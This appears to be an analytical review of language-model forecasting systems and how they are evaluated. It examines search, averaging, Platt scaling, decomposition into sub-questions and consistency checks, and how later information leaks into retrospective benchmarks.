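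The supervisor issues queries only where complete forecasts conflict, and these queries are the closest thing the system has to sub-questions. No stage splits the question into parts before research begins.

### Agentic search against fixed queries

To test search, Alur and colleagues switched off the supervisor and the scaling. They compared a fixed version, in which the model wrote three queries at the start and read the results, with an agentic version, in which it could keep searching. They tried both with two commercial search services, which they call A and B, on 498 forecasts from ForecastBench. Without any search, the score was 0.1230.

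| Search service | Fixed queries | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |
| A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |

Agentic search improved the score by 0.0034 with either service. Switching from service B to service A improved it slightly more, by about 0.0042. The best version may also have had an internal news collection, so some of its advantage could come from better sources. The best service may depend on the system, since Metaculus found no consistent winner among search providers over three seasons of its tournaments.

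Karger and colleagues had found that news articles made forecasts worse on the same benchmark. Alur and colleagues suggest that this happened because the search was poor and many of the prompts included market prices. They tested the second explanation on the 76 market questions, where the price alone scored 0.096.

| | Without market price | With market price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
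| Agentic search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

They conclude that a market price greatly reduces the effect of search, but the table hardly supports this. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. When the model had no search, the price could replace some of the missing news, but search was still useful when the model had the price. Poor search is therefore the better explanation for the earlier result, though the evidence comes from only 76 questions.

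The live test gives the strongest evidence for search, because the answers did not yet exist. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market price scored 0.111. The model's training data had ended more than a year earlier, and without search the model did much worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The difference that search made is too large to be chance, though the system's lead over the market could easily be chance.

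News can also mislead a model. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets, using each question's wording as the search query. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance questions but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. Only GPT-5's overall accuracy improved. The category results are rough because each category had only 25 questions. The Brier scores are even less reliable. GPT-4.1 is reported to have scored 0.40 on geopolitics with 88% of its answers right, but a forecaster with that accuracy cannot score worse than 0.34. Karkar and Chopra probably treated confidence in a No as the probability of Yes.

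Retrieved news turned some correct answers into mistakes. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, a model correctly answered No, then switched to Yes after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. Asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, the model without news took MATS to be an academic programme and answered correctly. The search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model changed both its interpretation and its answer. An agent that can search again might notice this kind of mix-up, but Karkar and Chopra did not test one.

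### What averaging can and cannot remove

Two runs of the same system on the same question can find different articles and reach different probabilities. Averaging removes this noise at a predictable rate. If V is the variance of the runs on a question, averaged over all questions, then

expected score with n runs = score with unlimited runs + V/n

On the 498 ForecastBench items, a single run of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. The formula gives a V of about 0.0047, so a run typically differed from the long-run average by about seven percentage points. With unlimited runs, the score would be about 0.1135. Averaging five runs gives 80% of the possible gain, and averaging ten gives 90%. This is consistent with Alur and colleagues' results on another set of questions, where scores improved sharply up to five runs and only slightly after that. The median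 and the trimmed mean did about as well as the mean. Murphy also found that scores kept improving as he averaged up to five runs, with a small further gain from averaging log odds instead of probabilities.

The remaining 0.1135 comes from errors that the runs share and from uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, the system's usual answer was wrong, and fifty more runs would only have given a more precise estimate of that answer.

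Sub-questions could help here by prompting searches the system would not otherwise make. But they could also improve a single run just by making it less erratic, which averaging several runs already does. A fair test would therefore compare sub-questions with several ordinary runs that use the same total compute. If the sub-questions add information, their advantage should remain after the forecasts from both methods are averaged and recalibrated.

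Combining different models can do more than repeating one, because different models make different mistakes. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* with 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information. They divided the forecasters into 16 groups and looked for pairs of weaker forecasters that could beat the strongest one in their group. With weights learned from separate training questions, they found a pair that matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 groups, and one that came within 5% of its score in all 16. Each group had about 70 candidate pairs, and some would do well by luck, so finding a good pair afterwards is easier than choosing one in advance. Combining more than two models did not consistently help.

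Averaging the forecasts of four plain models improved the score from 0.248, the mean of their individual scores, to 0.218. This gain of 0.030 was larger than the 0.010 from averaging three runs of the agent. Hsieh and colleagues compared the mean forecast with the best of the four models, GPT-4o, which scored 0.210, and concluded that averaging helps agents but not plain models. The mean forecast scored worse than GPT-4o because the other three models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

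### Does a supervisor beat the average?

Halawi and colleagues found that a model that merged six forecasts did worse than a plain average. Alur and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten forecasts per question.

| How the system combined the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads the ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
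| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches again | 0.1125 |

The merging model again did worse than the mean. Its written reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers, which averaging dilutes. On 7% of the questions, the model that had to pick one forecast chose one of the three worst.

The supervisor's advantage over the plain mean is only 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues report no significance test for it. Chance alone produces a larger difference between two of their tables, where the score of a single random forecast is 0.1182 in one and 0.1199 in the other. Averages of ten forecasts vary much less than single forecasts, so the gain may be real, but it needs confirmation.

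Murphy tried a version of the supervisor on his own ForecastBench questions and found that it did worse than the mean, though he calls the result preliminary and gives no figures. His final model read the agents' reasoning without their probabilities, and he does not mention a rule for keeping the mean when confidence was low. That rule may matter a great deal, because it lets the supervisor override the mean only when it has found something decisive.

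The test also cannot show whether aiming the extra searches at disagreements helps. The supervisor's forecast drew on more searches than the mean of the ten agents' forecasts, and any additional research might have helped as much. An eleventh agent with the same search budget would have been a useful control. Disagreements also cannot reveal a fact that all ten agents overlooked.

### Correcting hedged forecasts

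Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes language models hedge. Platt scaling, their correction, multiplies the log odds of a forecast by a constant a, which is the same as turning a probability p into

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The general form also multiplies pᵃ by a constant, which can correct a bias towards Yes or No, but the AIA Forecaster omits this constant. It sets a to √3, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022, so that the researchers could not tune the exponent to the benchmark.

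One of their examples of hedging is a forecast of whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month in 2024. The model's forecast was 0.60. The log odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, multiplying by √3 gives 0.702, and converting back to a probability gives 0.67. The index rose, so the score improved from 0.16 to 0.11. If it had fallen, the score would have worsened from 0.36 to 0.45. The correction improves the average score only if events forecast at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time, the midpoint between the old and new forecasts.

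It isn't clear that this forecast was hedged. The model had found that the index rises in about 61% of months, so 0.60 was reasonable, and the correction moved the forecast away from the base rate. Hedging is clearer in the forecast on César Cielo's world record in the 50 metres freestyle. The model calculated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but lowered its forecast to 0.97 to allow for unknowns. Platt scaling raises this to 0.998, but the Brier score improves by less than 0.001 because the score was already almost perfect. Most of the benefit comes from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, where one can rarely tell from a single forecast whether the model was hedging or sensibly uncertain.

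Averages may need correction even when no forecaster hedges. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen. Both forecast 75%, and so does their average. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and forecast 90%. Peng and colleagues trace this effect to earlier research on human forecasts. It is probably weaker for ten runs of one model, since the runs read much of the same news.

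On the 498 ForecastBench items, Platt scaling improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Learning the value of *a* from the other items gave 0.1071, and learning it from the older dataset of Halawi and colleagues gave 0.1104, still better than no correction. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and outside research, reports that a similar correction improved the bots' scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But Murphy found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a small one for Kimi K2.5. The right correction seems to depend on the model, so a fixed value that suited o3 may worsen the forecasts of a successor that hedges less.

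### The headline scores

Alur and colleagues describe their system as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It scored 0.1076 on the 498 ForecastBench items, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median (p = 0.15). On a later 602-item version, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152 (p = 0.09). The two sets probably overlap heavily, so the second result adds little independent support.

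The system's lead depends on Platt scaling. With the supervisor but no scaling, it scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. Their median forecast was unscaled, but when Alur and colleagues scaled it too, the system stayed ahead, even at the value of the scaling parameter *a* that gave the superforecasters their best score.

The supervisor's contribution is less clear. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the scaled plain mean of the forecasts and for the full system with its supervisor. If both figures are right, the supervisor's gain of 0.0015 disappeared after scaling.

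The p-values are also too optimistic. The superforecasters answered 200 questions, so the 498 items must include many of those questions at several dates. If an index is unusually high after 30 days, it is often still high after 90, and a test that treats the two outcomes as independent understates the uncertainty. The test also ignores variation between runs of the system.

MarketLiquid, a harder set, consisted of 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, each forecast at five dates. The system scored 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106 (p = 0.06). A weighted average of the two forecasts, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. The system therefore had some information that the market price lacked, or at least made different errors.

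The system had access to the market price on some of the ForecastBench questions, which complicates the comparison with superforecasters. All these scores except those from the 64 live markets come from retrospective tests, so they are only as reliable as the filters that hid later information from the system.

### How later information leaks in

The most obvious filter is a search engine's date setting. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the date limit set to the day each question opened. Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and at least one that gave a strong clue for 71%. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 55% and 81%. A language model did the grading and agreed with human graders on 76% of a sample.

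They describe four ways in which this happens:

- A publisher updates an old page. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar shows new headlines. A 2016 article carried a link to news of a North Korean missile test in December 2023.
- The page has the wrong date. One that was supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- An omission gives the answer away. A timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 contained no war, which settles whether there was one by 2024.

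Alur and colleagues found similar problems with live data. A search about the fashion company Tapestry, limited to July 2024, returned its share price from July 2025.

To measure the effect of leakage on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer, and 0.242 with only the pages that were free of later information, an average of 73 per question. For this model and these questions, search without leaked information barely improved the forecasts, and leakage could account for the whole apparent benefit of search.

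Search results can leak later information even after contaminated pages are removed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a search engine ranks old pages using present-day knowledge. When they searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. The choice of questions can also leak answers. If a test includes only resolved questions, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can appear before then only if the answer is already yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset give away their answers this way.

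Alur and colleagues used a language model to check 4,411 search results for leaks of later information, and it flagged 236. They then checked 502 of the results by hand, 81 flagged and 421 unflagged, and found leaks in 16 of the flagged results and 9 of the unflagged ones. From this they estimate that 1.65% of all results contained leaks.

That estimate is probably too low because it uses the model's detection rate in the sample, where it caught 16 of 25 leaks. Flagged results made up 16% of the sample but only 5% of the full set, which makes the detection rate look better than it is. If unflagged results in the full set leaked at the sample's rate of 9 in 421, the full set contains about 89 undetected leaks and 47 detected ones, together about 3% of all results.

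Each forecast uses many search results, so the share of questions affected can be much higher than the share of results. In another test by the same researchers, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076 on MarketLiquid, better than the market. They called the score a "mirage" after finding that 17% of the model's searches had leaked, which affected 57% of the benchmark.

Alur and colleagues checked how much the leaks could have affected the main system's score. Removing every flagged response raised the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 0.5 on any question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. Both increases are much smaller than the system's 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters. But both checks rely on the flags, and by the calculation above about two-thirds of the leaks were not flagged.

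Murphy used more safeguards against later information. He filtered search results by date, had a model remove suspicious ones, cut off data tools at the forecast date and blocked the websites used to resolve the questions. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining results.

### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

The best-known dispute over leakage began in September 2024 with the claim that FiveThirtyNine, a bot from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, was a superhuman forecaster. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that the bot is superhuman because it matched a crowd, and crowds forecast better than almost any individual.

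The bot used a prompt that told GPT-4o it was superhuman at forecasting and had it write search queries, summarise the results, weigh reasons for and against, and check its first probability before giving a final one. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the bot was right 87.7% of the time and the crowd 87.0%, a lead of about one question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a Brier score of 0.0999 for the bot, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling, applied only to the bot's forecasts, improved its score to 0.0934.

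Readers soon questioned the test in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A reader searched Google with a date limit of October 2023, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The bot's code did check for dates in the pages, but this article's publication date was also 2022. Paleka and colleagues note that the bot also discarded articles that obviously contained later information, a filter that can miss subtler cases.

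GPT-4o itself may have known some of the answers. Phan and colleagues assumed that its knowledge ended in October 2023, but Danny Halawi, the lead developer of the earlier system, found that it knew Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House late that month, the subject of one of the questions. He reran the bot on 324 questions that opened after November 2023, and it scored 0.195 to the crowd's 0.141. One commenter wanted someone else to check the rerun before trusting it, but a gap of 0.054 is hard to reconcile with crowd-level accuracy.

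The bot also made errors unrelated to leakage. It gave Iran a 35% chance of possessing a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040, although the second period includes the first. When a user asked whether two teams from California would meet in the 2025 NBA finals, the bot answered 15% and discussed injuries, coaching and the strength of the other Western teams. Looking up the teams' conferences would have shown that such a matchup is impossible, because the finals match the winners of the Eastern and Western Conferences and all of California's teams play in the West.

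## Tests of researched sub-questions and structured updates

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch ran the most direct test of decomposition in a language-model forecaster. When GPT-5 researched and forecast sub-questions before Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But several other things changed at the same time, so the sub-questions may not have caused the improvement.

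### Sub-questions with their own research

The experiment used 500 questions drawn at random from the set of 1,499, all due to resolve by the end of 2025. One question in the full set was whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would lift off on a second orbital mission between 15 October and 31 December. For each question an agent wrote three to five sub-questions. For the rocket these might be whether the company would finish an engine test by the end of October, or how often its announced launch dates slip. (These examples are invented.)

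The agent was told that colleagues who did not know the main question would forecast the sub-questions, so each one needed its own background and resolution criteria. This should keep an early opinion about the main question from biasing every estimate, which can easily happen when one model writes them all in a single answer. Gemini 3 Pro then read the ordinary research on the main question, along with the research and forecasts for the sub-questions. It was told to use the sub-forecasts if they helped, but not to anchor on them too much.

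For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also forecast the same 500 questions from the ordinary research alone.

| | Without sub-questions | With sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| 95% interval | 0.122 to 0.161 | 0.115 to 0.149 |
| Calibration error | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Discrimination | 0.091 | 0.083 |

Bosse and colleagues tested the difference by repeatedly resampling the 500 questions with replacement. The version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but this result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06 in a one-sided test and 0.11 in a two-sided test, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

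Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination gives a more troubling result for decomposition. Calibration error fell by 0.018, but discrimination got worse by 0.008. If sub-questions had supplied useful new information, the forecasts should have become better at separating events that happened from events that did not, and there is no sign that they did. The drop in discrimination could be chance, since ten bins and 500 questions give a noisy estimate. But the whole measured gain came from calibration, which a formula can often improve without sub-questions.

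Recalibration alone might have improved the score as much as the sub-questions did. With all calibration error removed, the version without sub-questions would have scored about 0.115 and the version with them about 0.124. Removing all of the error requires knowing the outcomes, but removing about a third of it from the version without sub-questions would have been enough to match the 0.132 scored with them. A crude correction might have come close. On the full set of questions, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Lowering every forecast by the average excess improves the Brier score by the square of that excess, here at least (0.37 − 0.29)², or about 0.006. The forecaster would have to learn the excess from earlier questions. Fixed Platt scaling of the kind the AIA Forecaster uses would not make this correction, because it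 pushes forecasts away from 0.5 in both directions.

Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a big institution has announced a plan, questions about whether it will act within three months almost always resolve No. Sub-questions may still have improved calibration by making forecasts reflect how many intermediate steps remain. If they do work this way, they would be useful where no past questions are available to learn a correction from, but the experiment did not test this guess.

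The research on the sub-questions could also draw on later news. GPT-5 researched them on 23 October, two days after most of the main research, and some failed searches were rerun on 27 October. About 146 of the 500 questions would be expected to resolve Yes, and if those events were spread evenly over the eleven weeks, about four would have happened in the two extra days. Turning four forecasts of 50% into correct certainties would improve the average score by 0.002, so the delay probably explains some of the gain but not most of it.

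The largest gap in the design is that it did not control for computation. Each forecast made with sub-questions used several additional rounds of research and several additional forecasts. Bosse and colleagues wanted to show that extra effort improves forecasts on their question set, so they did not need to match the effort between conditions. To isolate the effect of decomposition, the ordinary forecaster would have to research the whole question four or five more times, on the same day and with the same budget, and Gemini 3 Pro would have to read all of that research before forecasting. Extra runs on the whole question helped the AIA Forecaster without any decomposition, so extra work probably brings some gain whatever form it takes.

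### How many questions a small difference needs

A variance formula from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov shows how large such an experiment has to be. Suppose two systems give an event the probabilities b and p, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The difference between their Brier scores is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p)

Only x is uncertain. If the event's true chance is q, the variance of the difference is

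4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

The noise therefore depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. Two systems that always agree have no noise and no difference to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference d, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent questions is roughly

n = 6.2 × variance / d²

The table applies this to events with a 50% chance of happening. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate the row for a 15-percentage-point gap, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

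| Typical gap between the two forecasts | To detect 0.005 | To detect 0.01 | To detect 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 620 | 155 | 39 |
| 10 points | 2,470 | 620 | 155 |
| 15 points | 5,567 | 1,392 | 348 |
| 20 points | 9,890 | 2,470 | 620 |

A test needs fewer questions than this if their outcomes are fairly predictable, and more if the questions are correlated or if one system is much better on some questions and worse on others.

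In the sub-question experiment, a gain of 0.009 showed up in 94.4% of bootstrap samples, which implies a standard error of about 0.0057. With that much noise, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 1,000 questions, and detecting 0.009 takes about 1,200. With 500 questions, a real gain of 0.009 had only about an even chance of passing the test. FutureSearch had already researched 1,499 questions, so running the sub-questions on all of them would probably have established whether the gain was real, though not what caused it.

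### AuditForecast: a base probability and explicit updates

FutureSearch's design still lets a model make the final judgment freely. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* describes a more constrained system, AuditForecast, in which a single agent must fill in a form whose entries determine the forecast.

The agent first looks for a quantitative model that suits the question, such as a formula for how far a share price is likely to move in a day. It commits to the model before doing most of its research, then searches for the model's inputs and runs code to calculate a base probability. If no model fits, it estimates the base probability from a general assessment of the situation.

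Next the agent lists developments that the base probability leaves out. It drops any that the base already reflects (the scope check) and merges any that have the same underlying cause (the independence check). It then assigns each remaining development an odds multiplier, which is an estimated likelihood ratio, and multiplies the base odds by all of them.

In one published example, the agent forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. It used an overnight price of $296.71 and a typical daily movement of 1.53%, averaged from recent price swings and option prices. The shares had to rise by 1.1%, or 0.72 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a rise at least that large is 0.236.

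| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability from the price model | – | 0.308 | 0.236 |
| Stock index futures fell overnight | 0.85 | 0.262 | 0.208 |
| Shares passed $300 on four recent days but closed above it only once | 0.78 | 0.204 | 0.170 |
| Strong earnings and a $100 billion share buyback | 1.12 | 0.229 | 0.186 |

The shares closed below $300. Three "deep research" agents, which plan long searches and write reports, had given probabilities of 0.75, 0.45 and 0.43 after 21 to 33 searches each, compared with 12 searches for AuditForecast.

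Because every step is recorded, a reader can find weaknesses that would be hidden in a prose forecast. The agent noted the fall in index futures at about 12:07 a.m. and Apple's price at 1:08 a.m. By then Apple had slipped from its previous close of $297.84, so the base probably already included the bad news, and the first multiplier counted it again. The scope check did not catch this. The choice of starting price also affected the result more than all three factors together. The same formula gives 0.32 when it starts from the previous close.

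The record is less complete when the model is less strictly specified. For a baseball game that Seattle won against St. Louis, the agent reported a base probability of 0.47 for Seattle, using a formula that compares the teams' win rates. With the win rates it listed, the formula gives 0.34. The agent had moved the rates towards 50% because the season was young, but the report does not give the size of this adjustment, so readers cannot check it. The multipliers (0.90 for playing away, 1.60 for the better starting pitcher) then raised 0.47 to 0.56. Starting from 0.34, they would have given 0.43 and made St. Louis the favourite.

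### Where AuditForecast gained

The tests used live questions that resolved within a week, in April and May 2026, mostly from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The comparison agent used the same language model and searched the web repeatedly, but reached its probability by weighing the evidence in prose.

| Platform | Model | Prose agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
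| Polymarket | GPT-5.4 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Polymarket | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
| Polymarket | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
| Kalshi | GPT-5.4 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| Kalshi | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| Kalshi | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |

AuditForecast beat the prose agent in every row. Gemini 3 Flash answered a partly different set of questions, so its scores are not comparable with those of the other two models. On a third source, the benchmark FutureX, GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.1274 to 0.0922 and GPT-5.4 mini's hardly changed. These two models had only 49 FutureX questions, and the published averages imply that more than half of GPT-5.4's gain came from about five of them.

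AuditForecast's improvement on the prose agent's Brier score varied with the type of question, as the next table shows.

| Question type | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency prices (Polymarket) | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Share prices (Polymarket) | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Sports (Polymarket) | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Entertainment (Kalshi) | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.076 |
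| Finance (Kalshi) | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| Sports (Kalshi) | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.011 |

GPT-5.4 improved most on cryptocurrency and entertainment questions. The published entertainment example is whether a singer's songs would pass 206 million streams in a week, which an agent can estimate from daily figures. Scores on sports questions improved least on average, and on Polymarket they stayed close to 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%. No category covers politics, law or war, the usual subjects of judgmental forecasting. The averages imply that about three-quarters of the Polymarket questions were about share prices. The results therefore support this design for questions where a sensible formula exists, but provide little evidence about questions such as whether a minister will resign.

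On such questions, most of the accuracy seems to come from the formula. For 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the factors improved the score to 0.0938. Two models trained on time series scored about 0.124. The base probabilities for share prices also beat the market price. A textbook formula with public data should not beat a busy market by much, so these markets may have been thinly traded.

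The market comparison is thus weaker than it looks, and the comparison with the prose agent tests several changes at once. AuditForecast commits to a model, looks up specific inputs, calculates with code and then updates step by step. Any of these could have produced the gain, and running the calculation in code isn't decomposition. More search doesn't explain the gain, because in a test on 90 questions AuditForecast searched less than the prose agent at medium and high reasoning effort and still scored better. Its lead was largest at low effort, which suggests that the form supplies some of the structure that a model otherwise has to work out.

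*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* gives no confidence intervals for these scores. The 562 questions are not independent, because share prices tend to rise and fall together. On 22 April, for example, news of a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rally that affected many of the questions resolving that day. The number of independent tests is therefore much smaller than 562. If it were 562 and the two agents' forecasts typically differed by ten points, a gain of 0.0117 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The smaller number makes chance a more plausible explanation, but gains in all 18 cells of the table make it unlikely that the whole effect is luck.

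### Do the checks and multipliers matter?

The same researchers removed or replaced parts of the scaffold one at a time to find out which ones help. This is the right experiment, but it covered only 37 events.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Base probability only | 0.0802 |
| Factors added to or subtracted from the probability | 0.0807 |
| Model weighs the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
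| No scope check | 0.0817 |
| No independence check | 0.0824 |

Every incomplete version scored slightly worse than the base probability alone, but 37 events are too few to settle whether such small differences are real. If two versions typically differ by five points and the outcomes are as predictable as these scores suggest, the variance formula gives a standard error of nearly 0.005 for the difference in their scores. All the differences from the full version are between 0.004 and 0.006, or about one standard error. If the incomplete versions really are worse than the base probability, then listing extra factors does harm unless the agent checks them for overlap and combines them correctly, as the arithmetic of double counting would predict.

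Results on the same 37 events gave some support for choosing the model before searching. The base probability scored 0.0802 after an average of 12 searches when the agent chose the model first, compared with 0.0882 after 24 when it searched freely and chose the model afterwards. The drop in searches is large and easy to believe, but noise again makes the gain in accuracy uncertain.

A separate audit examined the individual factors on share-price questions. After the questions resolved, a language model reconstructed what had moved each price and compared this with the agent's list of factors. It judged 73% of the multipliers to be in the right direction and 66% to be of a reasonable size. When the size was wrong, the agent had usually overstated it. The agent included most of the factors it could have known about, but for the April rally it included the ceasefire as a factor in only about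 half of the forecasts, though it often mentioned the ceasefire in its search summary.

These percentages need some caution, because a judge that knows how the price moved can find reasons for the move, and random guessing would get about half the directions right. The overstatement is more useful, because it suggests that moving all the multipliers part of the way towards 1 might improve the forecasts. Researchers could test this on the recorded multipliers without running the agent again.

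### Consistency between the parts and the whole

If a model's probabilities obeyed the laws of probability, decomposing a question by formula would never change the forecast. For example, the model's probability for one event, multiplied by its probability for a second event given the first, would equal the probability it gives when asked about both at once. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how far real models depart from this consistency.

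They tested ten rules. The simplest requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Others check whether splitting a question gives the same answer as asking it directly. The chain rules split the question into two or three sequential steps, and the scenario rule splits it into two scenarios.

They measured all violations on one scale: the profit that someone betting against the forecaster could guarantee whatever happened. A model that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% loses at least 0.01 units, and they counted any guaranteed loss of 0.01 or more as a failure.

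OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the two-step chain rule in 41% of cases on one set of questions and 66% on the other, and the scenario rule in 47% and 45%. Splitting a question therefore gave a noticeably different answer from asking it whole about half the time. Decomposition could make forecasts better or worse, because the inconsistency alone is not evidence of which answer is better.

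Models that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate. Across the models tested, violations of the two-step chain rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For violations of the rule relating an event to its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so not every rule is informative. These correlations come from at most about fifteen models, several of them versions of one another, and more capable models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate.

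Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to make a model's forecasts more consistent. It asks GPT-4o mini a question along with related ones, then replaces the model's answers with the consistent set that would earn the imaginary bettor the largest guaranteed profit. One version used the scenario rule, which makes it a strict decomposition by formula. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but neither consistency on other rules nor accuracy reliably improved.

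The arithmetic helps to explain why. If the model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the program changes these to about 45% and 55%. The two forecasts together now earn a better logarithmic score whatever happens, which is what a guaranteed profit means. But if the event occurs, only the forecast for its opposite has improved, while the forecast for the event itself has worsened from 50% to 45%. The correction therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast on the original question. Consistency also doesn't require knowledge, since a forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies both the rule for opposites and the scenario rule.

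### Related questions or repeated runs

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used the reasoning behind each answer as well as the number. They give the example of two forecasts, one giving a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and the other a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one must be wrong, and while it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone, it might be possible from the research behind them.

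For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote three kinds of related questions: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of stricter or looser versions. Each group had about seven questions, including the original. GPT-5.1 researched and forecast each one separately. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and gave new probabilities. The researchers had trained it on past questions with three goals of about equal weight: accuracy, consistency within the group, and staying close to the original forecasts.

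The test set had 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, after the models' training data ended. The method improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced each kind of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. The researchers also gave the small model ten separate runs of the original question in place of related questions and trained it in the same way, a comparison that the sub-question experiment lacked.

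| Version | Brier score | Change | p-value against the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.1 forecast | 0.1517 | – | 0.001 |
| Full method with related questions | 0.1375 | −9.3% | – |
| No training for consistency | 0.1370 | −9.7% | 0.70 |
| Ten runs of the same question | 0.1382 | −8.9% | 0.78 |
| Plain average of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.6% | 0.21 |
| Smallest change that makes forecasts consistent | 0.1474 | −2.8% | 0.001 |
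| Related questions without their reasoning | 0.1476 | −2.7% | 0.0002 |

Related questions beat repeated runs by 0.0007. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.0024, so the data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 0.005 for related questions to a disadvantage of 0.004. Confirming an advantage as small as 0.0007 would take about 160,000 questions. For practical purposes, the accuracy came from having a trained model read several pieces of reasoning, and it made little difference whether they answered the same question or neighbouring ones. The comparison slightly favours repetition, which had ten runs against seven for related questions, but that difference is too small to have hidden a large benefit from related questions.

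A plain average of ten runs, which needs no training, achieved about 70% of the gain. The full method's lead of 0.004 over that average is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and at the observed noise level a study would need about 8,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The fixed Platt scaling that helped the AIA Forecaster made these forecasts 1.7% worse, so not every simple correction carries over to a newer model.

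Training for consistency did not improve accuracy either, and the version without it scored slightly better. The related questions did improve consistency. They reduced violations among opposites and alternatives by 86%, compared with 58% for ten runs of the same question. Consistency matters to someone who uses several forecasts in one decision.

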